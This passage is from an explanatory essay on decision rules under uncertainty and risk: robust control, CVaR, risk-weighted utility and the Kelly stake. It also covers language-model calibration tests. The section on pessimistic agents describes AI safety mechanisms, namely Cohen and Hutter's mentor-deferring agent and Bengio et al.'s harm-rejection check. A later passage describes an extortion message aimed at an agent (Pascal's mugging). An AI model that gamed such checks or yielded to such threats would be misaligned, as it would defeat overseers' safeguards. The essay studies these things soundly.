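Without the reserve, the clinic has a 1% chance of losing 50. At θ = 50, the judged cost of that risk is 50 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e), or 0.85. With the reserve, the judged cost is about 0.99 at every value of θ in the table, so the agent switches to the reserve when θ falls below about 40.

| Price of distortion (θ) | Chance of need after distortion, without the reserve | Judged cost without the reserve | Choice |
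|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1.0% | 0.50 | no reserve |
| 50 | 2.7% | 0.85 | no reserve |
| 40 | 3.4% | 0.98 | no reserve, barely |
| 25 | 6.9% | 1.55 | reserve |
| 10 | 60% | 9.06 | reserve |

At θ = 50 the opponent raises the chance of need to 2.7%, above the clinic's threshold, yet the agent still goes without the reserve. The distortion raises the expected cost to 1.34, but the agent subtracts a penalty of 0.48 because a more distorted forecast deserves less weight. As θ grows, the agent approaches the ordinary expected-cost rule, and as θ falls towards zero it approaches maximin. The distorted chance helps show whether the agent is too pessimistic. A manager may accept that a forecast of 1% could really be 3%, but an agent with θ = 10 is preparing for a 60% chance of need.

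The last formula contains no opponent, so it also describes a *risk-sensitive* agent, which trusts its model completely but counts large losses more than in proportion to their size. When θ is large, the result is close to the expected loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2θ. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) describes this link between risk-sensitive and robust control as well known. A tester therefore cannot tell from an order for the reserve whether the agent doubts its 1% or dislikes large losses. To find out, the tester could offer it the same losses at known odds, as in Ellsberg's first urn. If doubt was the only reason for the hedge, the agent should now minimize expected cost.

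Hansen and colleagues note that the agent can equivalently be described as maximising as usual, but with slanted expectations. The slant depends on the action and its costs, so the slanted expectations are not a forecast. An agent that acts as though the chance of need were 6.9% should still report 1% to anyone who asks, so that they don't add their own hedge to a number that already includes one. Ellsberg made the same distinction when he called his decision-maker conservative rather than pessimistic, because such a person does not actually expect the worst.

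*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) applies similar mathematics to an agent's actions instead of its model of the world. The agent starts from habitual frequencies for its actions, and moving away from them adds a penalty equal to the relative entropy divided by a parameter β. Suppose an agent orders the reserve half the time by habit, and β is 4. With a 1% chance of need, its best policy is to order the reserve in 12% of months. Its expected cost is 0.56, and the penalty brings the total to 0.64. Ortega shows that a game in which an opponent alters the costs of the actions gives the same total. Here the opponent raises the cost of going without from 0.50 to 0.64 and lowers the cost of ordering from 0.99 to 0.64, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two. On this reading, the policy is a hedge against such changes, and the penalty of 0.08 is the amount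 they add to its expected cost.

By this argument, reluctance to leave a habit always insures against some change in cost, but that does not make present-anchoring rational. The insurance covers only the changes that the agent's own habits and β define, and Ortega warns that the loss can be arbitrarily bad outside them. β also has no single correct value. To defend its habit as a hedge, an agent has to show that the changes it insures against resemble a real danger.

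### Changing plans partway through

An agent with a set of probabilities may make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, an agent using maxmin expected utility prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because the worst-case chance of winning is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

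Suppose someone draws the ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. Otherwise the choice is between red and black, and the agent updates every probability in its set. Red now has a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3. The agent therefore switches to "red or yellow", the bet it ranked lower at the start, and might even pay money to do so. An agent that foresaw this would rather not be told whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free, so Good's theorem on the value of free information does not hold for this rule.

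The agent can avoid the problem by committing to its original plan, but then it must stick to that plan even when another choice later looks better. It can instead build the set so that plans and later choices agree. Hansen and colleagues do this by tracking how much distortion the imagined opponent still has available, and show that the resulting decisions are consistent over time in a useful sense. If an agent that places monthly orders gave the opponent a fresh allowance of distortion at each decision, it could repeatedly hedge against more misfortune than it thought plausible over the whole year.

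### What the set leaves out

A robust rule protects only against the possibilities in its set. With relative entropy, the opponent can make an unlikely event more likely, but it cannot raise the probability of an event that the forecast treats as impossible, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If the agent's model assigns zero probability to a recall of the new drug, no value of θ will make the agent prepare for one. In the continuous-time models that Hansen and colleagues study, the opponent can change the direction in which conditions tend to drift but not how much they fluctuate.

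Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate two kinds of doubt that a single set can blur. An agent may not know how much weight to give each of its models, and it may also suspect that all of them are wrong. In the clinic example, every patient might tolerate the new drug under one model, while some do not under another. A range of weights on these two models covers the first doubt. To cover the second, the agent has to include unlisted variations of each model. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* does this by requiring only that the variations be statistically close to a listed model. That helps when a model is slightly wrong, but a recall unlike anything in either model can still lie outside the set.

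### Agents designed to be pessimistic

Researchers have proposed such rules for advanced AI agents to prevent harm that the designers cannot describe beforehand. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that learns from rewards. Cohen and Hutter drop the assumption, made in most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning, that the environment has a limited number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in.

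Their agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, then follows the plan with the highest score. Since such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. To decide whether to defer, it draws a possible world and a possible mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if that mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

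Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model, and c depends on the event.

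The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true model until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the second model stays in the agent's set, and causing the event looks worthless in the worst case. The agent doesn't need a description of the event or a warning that it is bad.

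The required β can be very close to 100%. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the twin with 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter reply that watching the mentor for a while first would raise the true model's probability. The guarantee also assumes that the true model is in the agent's collection, which in general requires a collection so large that no computer could run the agent. Cohen and Hutter also cite an experiment by Gaskett in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

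The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. When conditions change, the right action may be one that nobody has taken before, such as ordering from a new kind of supplier. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to its mentor to try such an action first. If the mentor also stays with what worked before, the agent may do no better.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check that rejects an agent's action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The paper compares this to a committee of experts in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the right one.

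A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable model. The earlier agent gave 90% to a model with a 0.5% chance of need and 10% to one with a 5.5% chance, for an average of 1%. If the clinic accepts at most a 2% chance that a patient goes without, the agent can skip the reserve under a check that uses the average. Under a check that uses the highest chance among plausible models, the result depends on α. With α at 0.004, both models are plausible, so the highest chance is 5.5% and the agent can't skip the reserve. With α at 0.2, only the first model is plausible, so the highest chance is 0.5% and the agent can skip it.

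Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the check has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never underestimating the risk, however long the agent runs. For a 95% guarantee when the true theory starts at a probability of 10%, α must be below 0.005. Their simpler rule uses only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. It needs no α, but its guarantee holds only after enough data and only if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, so an agent that expects conditions to change cannot rely on that guarantee.

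Neither guarantee limits false alarms. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and they list this as an open problem. The check also doesn't account for the loss from rejecting an action. The threshold rule compares the loss from a wasted reserve with the loss from a missing one, but with this check the designer has to make that comparison when setting the limit on harm.

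They tested the checks on a simulated game with ten actions and at most 25 turns, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the check rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the average of all the theories, and was sometimes worse on both deaths and reward. However, the agent began with exactly the right probabilities for the possible games, so the average was already a sound guide, which left little for the cautious set to correct.

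The limit on the chance of harm per action also mattered. Many agents died even when the check used the true theory, because it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, and 25 actions at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time. To keep the chance over the whole game to at most 10%, a designer would have to set the limit per action at about 0.4%.

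## How much expected value to give up for protection against the worst outcomes

An agent can trust its probabilities completely and still want protection from a rare loss. If the clinic has a known 1% chance of needing its reserve, keeping the reserve raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.99 but removes a 1% chance of losing 50. A risk-neutral agent won't accept the extra 0.49. A *risk-averse* agent will accept a worse average, up to some limit, in exchange for a narrower spread of outcomes. Decision theorists and financial analysts set that limit differently because they disagree about why one large loss might be worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

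### Valuing money less as wealth grows

An extra unit of money usually matters more to someone who has little. An agent can account for this by using *curved utility*. It still maximises an average, but it averages utility instead of money, and utility rises more and more slowly as wealth grows.

Suppose the clinic's costs are financial and its utility is the natural logarithm of the money it has left. With funds of 60 units, its expected utility is

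0.99 × ln 59 + 0.01 × ln 60 = 4.0777 with the reserve, and

0.99 × ln 60 + 0.01 × ln 10 = 4.0764 without it.

The agent should order the reserve, but it should not if the clinic had 100 units of money. The choice changes at about 63 units. The possible loss is 50 units in every case, but it would take most of a poorer clinic's money.

This approach gives a reason for caution and keeps the consistency of ordinary expected utility. Its weakness is that the curve has to account for every kind of caution. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, utility is a straight line, and the team should go to the second accident, where it saves 1.5 people on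 average. Thoma expects many people would choose the certain rescue, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows another problem with curved utility. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich they were. If curved utility explains this, they must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount. The first refusal implies that the utility of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh each time wealth grows by $210, so even an unlimited prize adds only a limited amount of utility. A utility curve that makes an agent slightly cautious about small orders, whatever its budget, can therefore make it absurdly cautious about large ones.

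### Averaging the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. For the clinic without a reserve, the worst 5% of months consist of the 1% in which it loses 50 and another 4% in which it loses nothing, so the 5% CVaR is

(1% × 50 + 4% × 0) / 5% = 10.

With the reserve, the clinic loses 1 in each of its worst months, so the 5% CVaR is 1. A robust agent would also get 10 if its imagined opponent could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20.

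An agent can combine CVaR with the mean by giving CVaR a weight w and the mean the rest. It is indifferent between the two actions when

(1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 10 = (1 − w) × 0.99 + w × 1,

which gives w = 0.49/9.49, or about 5%. With any larger weight on CVaR, the agent orders the reserve.

The argument for CVaR is that it measures the losses a manager fears, in the same units as the costs, and reflects how large the rare losses are. A cruder measure, *value at risk*, is the loss the clinic exceeds in only 5% of months. Without a reserve, the clinic's value at risk is zero, and it would still be zero if the rare loss were 50,000.

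The argument against using CVaR alone is that it ignores everything outside the worst cases. If a needless reserve cost 9 instead of 1, its 5% CVaR would be 9, still below 10, so the agent would choose it. The agent would then accept an average cost of 8.91 to avoid an average loss of 0.5. It would also place no value on a free improvement to the other 95% of months. This violates a principle that Easwaran (2026) restates in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, that an improvement in any possible outcome should make an action better, though not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. Including the mean satisfies the principle because every outcome then affects the evaluation.

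Someone also has to choose what fraction of outcomes to count as the worst. Without the reserve, the clinic's CVaR is 50 for the worst 1% of months, 10 for the worst 5% and 1 for the worst half.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak treats the attitude to risk as a separate ingredient, alongside utilities and probabilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to equal or beat, and adds each possible improvement on it. A *risk function*, r, determines how much an improvement counts, given the agent's chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, the *risk-weighted expected utility* of an action is

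u(x₁) + sum over i ≥ 2 of r(Pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where Pᵢ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that the agent gets half the time counts for only a quarter of its size, so the agent is cautious.

Let the clinic's utility be minus its cost. With r(p) = p², the value is

−50 + 0.99² × 50 = −0.995 without the reserve, and

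−1 + 0.01² × 1 = −0.9999 with it.

The agent narrowly decides against ordering the reserve. This risk function lowers the clinic's threshold for ordering from a 2% chance of need to about 1%. With r(p) = p³, going without the reserve has a value of −1.485 and ordering it has a value of −1.000, so the agent orders it.

The main argument for the rule is that it makes sense of choices that many thoughtful people make and that no utility curve can explain. The best-known example is from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the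 second implies the opposite. The rule can produce both preferences. Suppose r(p) = p², and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million is then worth 1 and the lottery 0.9901, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121.

The main argument against it is that the agent, like one using maxmin expected utility, may give up utility to avoid learning something. Suppose the agent can learn in advance whether the lottery ticket is one of the 89% that pay $1 million. If it is not, the lottery offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth 1.65, so the agent will choose it over the certain million. Hearing the news therefore leads to the same results as choosing the lottery at the start, which the agent values at 0.9901. It would give up almost 0.01 in utility to stay ignorant and keep the certain million. According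 to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that the news does no harm if the agent can make a plan and keep to it, and that an agent that cannot bind itself should predict its own later choice, in which case giving up utility to avoid the news is its best available option.

The weighted mix of mean and CVaR is a special case of Buchak's rule, so it has the same problem with information. The mix is easier for a manager to set, because "Give 5% of the weight to the average of the worst 5% of months" is easier to discuss than a risk function. Buchak's version shows more clearly what the agent gives up in consistency.

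### Repeated decisions

Repeating a decision many times can remove most of the need for caution. Suppose a hospital group places 1,000 such orders, and the clinics' needs are independent. The group loses 500 on average without reserves and 990 with them, and the chance that it loses more without them is about 0.3%. The 5% CVaR of the total is about 850 without reserves and 996 with them. An agent that used CVaR alone would buy every reserve if it judged each order separately, but none if it judged the total.

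Maximising the average outcome works when losses add up and a group can absorb them. If each result changes how much the agent can risk next time, the average can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any fraction of its money at even odds and wins 60% of the time. It maximises its average wealth by staking everything each time. After ten rounds the average is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the agent has a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

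John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the rate at which wealth grows. With a stake of fraction f, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and over many rounds the growth per round approaches

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f),

where p is the chance of winning. Growth is highest where its slope is zero:

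p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1.

For a 60% chance, the *Kelly stake* is 20%. An agent that wrongly believes its chance is 70% will stake 40%.

| Stake | Growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times |
| 20% | 2.01% | 7.5 times | 50 times |
| 40% | −0.24% | 0.78 times | 2,200 times |

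The overconfident agent typically loses money on a favourable bet, while a few lucky sequences push the average up to 2,200. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give an approximation for chances near one half. If the true chance of winning exceeds one half by δ and the agent's estimate is wrong by e, growth is about 2(δ² − e²), as long as the agent still bets. Growth disappears when the error is as large as the advantage. Here δ and e are both 10 percentage points, so the approximation gives zero, close to the exact −0.24%.

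Many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction of what Kelly's formula gives, which hedges against errors in their own estimates. On an even-money bet, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of winning but halves its Kelly stake bets 20% of its funds, which is the right amount if the true chance is 60%. If the agent instead correctly believes the chance is 60%, halving its stake to 10% reduces its growth rate by a quarter. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends a reduced stake to anyone who may have overestimated their advantage, but calls the choice of fraction arbitrary.

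Evidence about past errors makes the choice of how much expected value to give up less arbitrary. According to *Optimal Betting* (2025), earlier research suggests that staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount after moving the estimates toward more modest values. This is the same correction used for the optimizer's curse. An agent that lowers its estimate from 70% to 60% based on its record, then halves its stake because it might be wrong, counts the same doubt twice.

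In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to increase growth by allowing for the typical size of errors. This is probably because the best fraction depends on the true advantage, which the agent doesn't know. In their model, with errors that average zero, the best fraction is about 56% when the typical error is as large as the advantage and 90% when it is a third as large.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating growth as everyone's goal. Over enough rounds, an agent using the Kelly stake will almost certainly end up ahead of one that always stakes a different fraction. But this result doesn't limit how far behind the agent can fall in the remaining cases, and some people care about those cases more than others do. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake about 10% at a 60% chance of winning, whether they face one round or a million. Maximising growth amounts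 to having logarithmic utility, so Kelly's formula assumes one attitude to risk and is not evidence that everyone should share it.

### When a loss ends the process

A clinic that would close after a single loss of 50 has about a 45% chance of closing within five years if it never keeps a reserve. If closing would destroy future benefits worth more than 49, even a risk-neutral agent should order the reserve. Including those benefits, the expected loss from a month without it is more than 0.01 × (50 + 49), or 0.99.

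*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies this effect in a simple model where an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe step and a gamble, and the process ends permanently if the agent's position falls to zero. The agent values each extra unit of money equally and maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards slightly discounted. In one example, the safe step gains 1, while the gamble has a 65% chance of winning 24 and otherwise loses 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy is to take the safe step as long as a single loss could end the process.

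The threat of catastrophe lowers the value of the agent's position by some amount, and Chen derives how this shortfall changes far from the danger. A win multiplies it by some factor z, which is less than 1. If a loss is r times as large as a win, a loss multiplies the shortfall by z⁻ʳ. Today's shortfall must equal tomorrow's average shortfall times the discount factor β, which determines z:

β × [p × z + (1 − p) × z⁻ʳ] = 1.

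The harm from a loss, divided by the benefit from a win, is then

λ = (z⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − z).

With wins and losses of equal size (r = 1), a 65% chance of winning and β = 0.95, z is about 0.467 and λ is 2.14, so a loss takes away about twice as much future value as an equal win adds. Psychologists have estimated a similar ratio for people, about 2.25, but they usually attribute it to *loss aversion*, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains that Chen's agent does not have.

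The ratio compares changes in future value. Far from catastrophe, both changes shrink towards zero, so the agent takes the gamble even though λ is above 2. It becomes visibly cautious near catastrophe. The model has only two actions and known odds, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains human behaviour.

The danger of ruin can also make an agent take more risk. In another of Chen's examples, the safe step loses 16, and the gamble loses 18 on average but has a 40% chance of winning 30. The safe step would lead to certain ruin, so when the agent's balance is close to zero, the best policy is to gamble to delay ruin. An operator who sees an agent take a desperate risk should check whether the agent expects to fail anyway.

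### Whose attitude to risk

An AI agent usually takes risks on behalf of someone else. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two ways to think of such an agent. If it is a *proxy*, it should copy its user's attitude to risk. A personal assistant that books a restaurant could then reasonably risk a wasted evening for one user but not for another, even if both rank the restaurants the same way. If the agent is an *off-the-shelf tool*, its developer should set its attitude to risk, or limit it tightly, to get good results.

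Thoma shows that this choice can change the right action. If the rescue centre's agent stands in for a human coordinator who will face such a decision once, it should be able to choose the certain rescue. Designers could let users set the level of caution, or adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable when they don't know a user's own. But a designer or regulator decides for many centres at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that only risk neutrality is reasonable for someone in that position.

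The same reasoning favours going without reserves across the hospital group, but the group's savings may not help the clinic that runs out. A designer who uses the group's total to justify risk neutrality should also ask whether anyone will compensate the people who bear the losses.

### When many copies fail together

Thoma's calculation depends on the cases being independent. If all 100 gambles succeed or fail together, there is a 50% chance that nobody survives, and repeating the gamble offers no more protection than taking it once. The hospital group has the same problem if one event, such as a recall of the new drug, would make all 1,000 clinics need the old one at once.

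| 1,000 clinics | Mean cost without reserves | 5% CVaR without reserves | 5% CVaR with reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs are independent | 500 | about 850 | 996 |
| All need the drug at once, or none does | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Each clinic's risk and the mean cost are the same in both rows, so nobody could tell the two situations apart by examining one clinic's agent.

Copies of one AI model are likely to misread the same evidence in the same way, so their errors can be correlated. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for managing investments, warns that errors from a shared model could turn 21 different methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and combining them with conventional optimisation programs. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models as traders, argues that adding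 models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, measures the dependence in a simulation of AI agents that manage money for millions of people. If N agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, they vary together about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent agents would. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Kohli estimates a correlation of about 0.5 from the market shares of AI providers, measured agreement between models and an assumed amount of personalisation. Millions of agents then amount to about two independent investors. Even a correlation of 0.1 would limit the number to ten.

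However, the market-wide selling and large falls in the simulation came from automatic protection, not from the shared views, which mostly moved money from one stock to another. This protection included rules that sell shares when prices become more volatile or when a client has lost more than 15%. Each rule is sensible for one client, but when many agents sell at once, prices fall further and trigger more selling. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points.

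Spreading clients evenly over ten AI providers made no measurable difference to the worst falls that the agents caused. Varying the settings of the protective rules reduced those falls by 52%. Combining this with slower selling and a limit on trading under stress reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Having more providers did help when an error affected only one of them. False information that reached only the dominant provider's agents, about 80% of the total, pushed prices down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

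Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and don't use language models, and the simulation leaves out investors who might anticipate the selling and trade against it. The percentages may therefore be far from those in a real market. The mechanism also applies outside markets, because any hedge that uses a shared resource becomes less reliable when everyone uses it at once. For example, a clinic's plan to buy emergency stock from a neighbour fails if the neighbour's agent has the same plan. An operator with many copies of an agent should therefore measure the CVaR of their combined losses and vary the conditions under which the copies act.

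### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying losses by probabilities can give bad results when a loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the clinic's agent receives a message threatening harm worth a trillion units unless the clinic pays 100. If the agent gives the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, paying prevents an expected loss of 1,000, so it should pay. If it lowers the chance to one in a trillion, it should refuse, but the sender can just as easily threaten a loss a thousand times larger. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Even without a dishonest sender, an agent that can imagine enough disasters could spend its whole budget on precautions.

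Risk aversion makes this worse by giving bad outcomes extra weight. With r(p) = p², a very unlikely worst outcome gets a weight of about twice its probability, and with a 5% CVaR it gets 20 times.

One response is to limit utility, so that no outcome counts as worse than some maximum loss. If that maximum is a million units, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster can never justify giving up more than 0.001 units. But the agent then stops distinguishing between disasters beyond the limit. It would reject a certain loss of a million in favor of a gamble with a 1% chance of losing nothing and a 99% chance of losing a billion, because it counts the billion as a million. Having losses approach the limit gradually reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Someone also has to choose the limit, and one low enough to prevent manipulation may be lower than the damage a real disaster could do.

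The agent can instead ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million. Clatterbuck and colleagues list this among the attitudes people may hold toward risk, and note that it means disregarding very unlikely good outcomes as well as bad ones. This lets the agent dismiss the threatening message however large the threat. But the agent will also see no benefit in removing a risk of catastrophe below that level, even when doing so has no downside, which violates the principle that every possible improvement should count.

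When an agent ignores risks below a probability threshold, the result also depends on how it divides up the possibilities. A fire with a chance of one in 100,000 is above the threshold, but if the agent lists 20 separate causes with a chance of one in two million each, it ignores them all. Adding up the chances of every cause of the same harm avoids this, but the problem can return when many copies of the agent act. If a million copies each take an action with an independent one-in-two-million chance of disaster, every copy ignores the risk, yet the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Applying the threshold to all the copies' actions together would prevent this, but over enough actions almost any risk would exceed it, and the agent would again have to account for tiny probabilities.

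## What tests of language models with stated costs show

A language model that can state a probability and is given the cost of each kind of error has the information it needs to apply the threshold rule. Researchers test whether models follow the rule by stating the costs in a prompt and asking for one decision or a short series. A bad decision can come from a wrong probability, a mistake in going from the probability to an action, or both. Results also vary by model, and some of the most discouraging come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

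### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval. A model sees an exam question and a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the threshold rule tells it to answer when

c > λ/(1 + λ).

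With a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure. That threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. Abstaining is the hedge, because the model gives up a likely point to avoid risking a large loss.

The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models released by the end of 2025. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is extremely hard; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic. Raising the penalty hardly increased how often the models abstained. It hardly changed their stated confidence either, which is appropriate because a penalty does not affect the chance of being right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

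Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for two models at penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so results at different penalties are comparable.

| Questions | Model | Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the threshold rule |
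|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| HLE | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-mini | 0.09 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.07 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5-mini | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| GSM8K | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

On GPQA Diamond, the models' confidence was fairly accurate, and their losses came mostly from poor choices. Applying the rule to their confidence turned those losses into small gains. On HLE, inaccurate confidence and poor choices both contributed to the losses. The rule removed 84% of GPT-5-mini's loss and about two thirds of Gemini-3-Flash's, but both models still scored below the 0 they would have earned by abstaining on every question. The remaining losses came from questions on which a model's confidence was above the threshold but higher than its accuracy justified.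 The paper mostly emphasizes the gap between confidence and choice, but better choices alone would not have eliminated the losses on these hardest questions.

The rule can also hurt an underconfident model. GPT-5-nano answered nearly all the GSM8K questions correctly but gave an average confidence of only 81%. Across all penalties, applying the rule lowered its score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425, because it made the model abstain on questions it had right.

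### Contracts with a fixed stake

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed models' poor decisions almost entirely to mistaken beliefs about their own chances of success. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before writing any code, the model stated its likelihood of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result, and it could always see the record of earlier contracts. The researchers ran 512 such sequences for each model. They chose tasks so that a model could do half of them, which meant that accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average.

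All the models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were overconfident, but their decisions closely matched the likelihoods of success they stated. For each model at each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found a cut-off in stated likelihood that separated nearly all the contracts it accepted from those it declined. They concluded that the models chose roughly rationally given their beliefs, and lost money because they overestimated their chances of success.

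Some models improved with experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before, and its profit was about zero. Sonnet's main change was to require a higher likelihood of success before accepting an offer. Its stated likelihoods fell only a little, and it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do.

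Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but it could also be a correction for overconfidence. If a model's 80% forecasts come true half the time, it gains nothing on average by accepting those contracts. It can decline them either by lowering the forecasts to 50% or by keeping the forecasts and refusing any contract with a forecast below, say, 90%. The second method is a hedge against its own forecasts, and it works as long as the forecasts stay wrong in the same way.

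### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments set different standards for a good choice. RiskEval compares a model's choices with the correct cut-off for each penalty. The contract experiment kept the stakes fixed, and the researchers looked for the cut-off that best fitted the model's choices. For a gain and a loss of $1, a risk-neutral model should accept anything above 50%, but by the second standard a model that consistently used a cut-off of 85% would also count as rational, though unusually risk-averse.

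The two findings could both be true of one model if its choices follow its confidence but ignore the costs. For example, a model that acts whenever it is at least 60% sure, whatever the stakes, would pass the contract test perfectly. In RiskEval, the same model would answer a question at 80% confidence even with a penalty of 10 or 100, for expected scores of −1.2 and −19.2 respectively.

The prompts also encouraged different choices. The RiskEval prompt encouraged answering by calling the model "a careful expert test-taker" and requesting its "best answer". The contract prompt instructed the model to decline any contract it was not confident about, and described past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The RiskEval models could work out an answer before deciding whether to give it, while the contract models decided before starting the work. The contract models also wrote their likelihood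 estimate and decision together, which may have made the two agree more than they would have in separate conversations.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 use a better test, in which the costs vary and the model makes a plain choice between two actions and gives its probability separately.

### Emergency triage

A doctor who sends a healthy patient to an emergency department wastes time and money, while one who sends a critically ill patient home may cause a death. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this choice on 1,248 versions of patient descriptions written by clinicians. The cases were invented, but hospitals face the same asymmetry every day.

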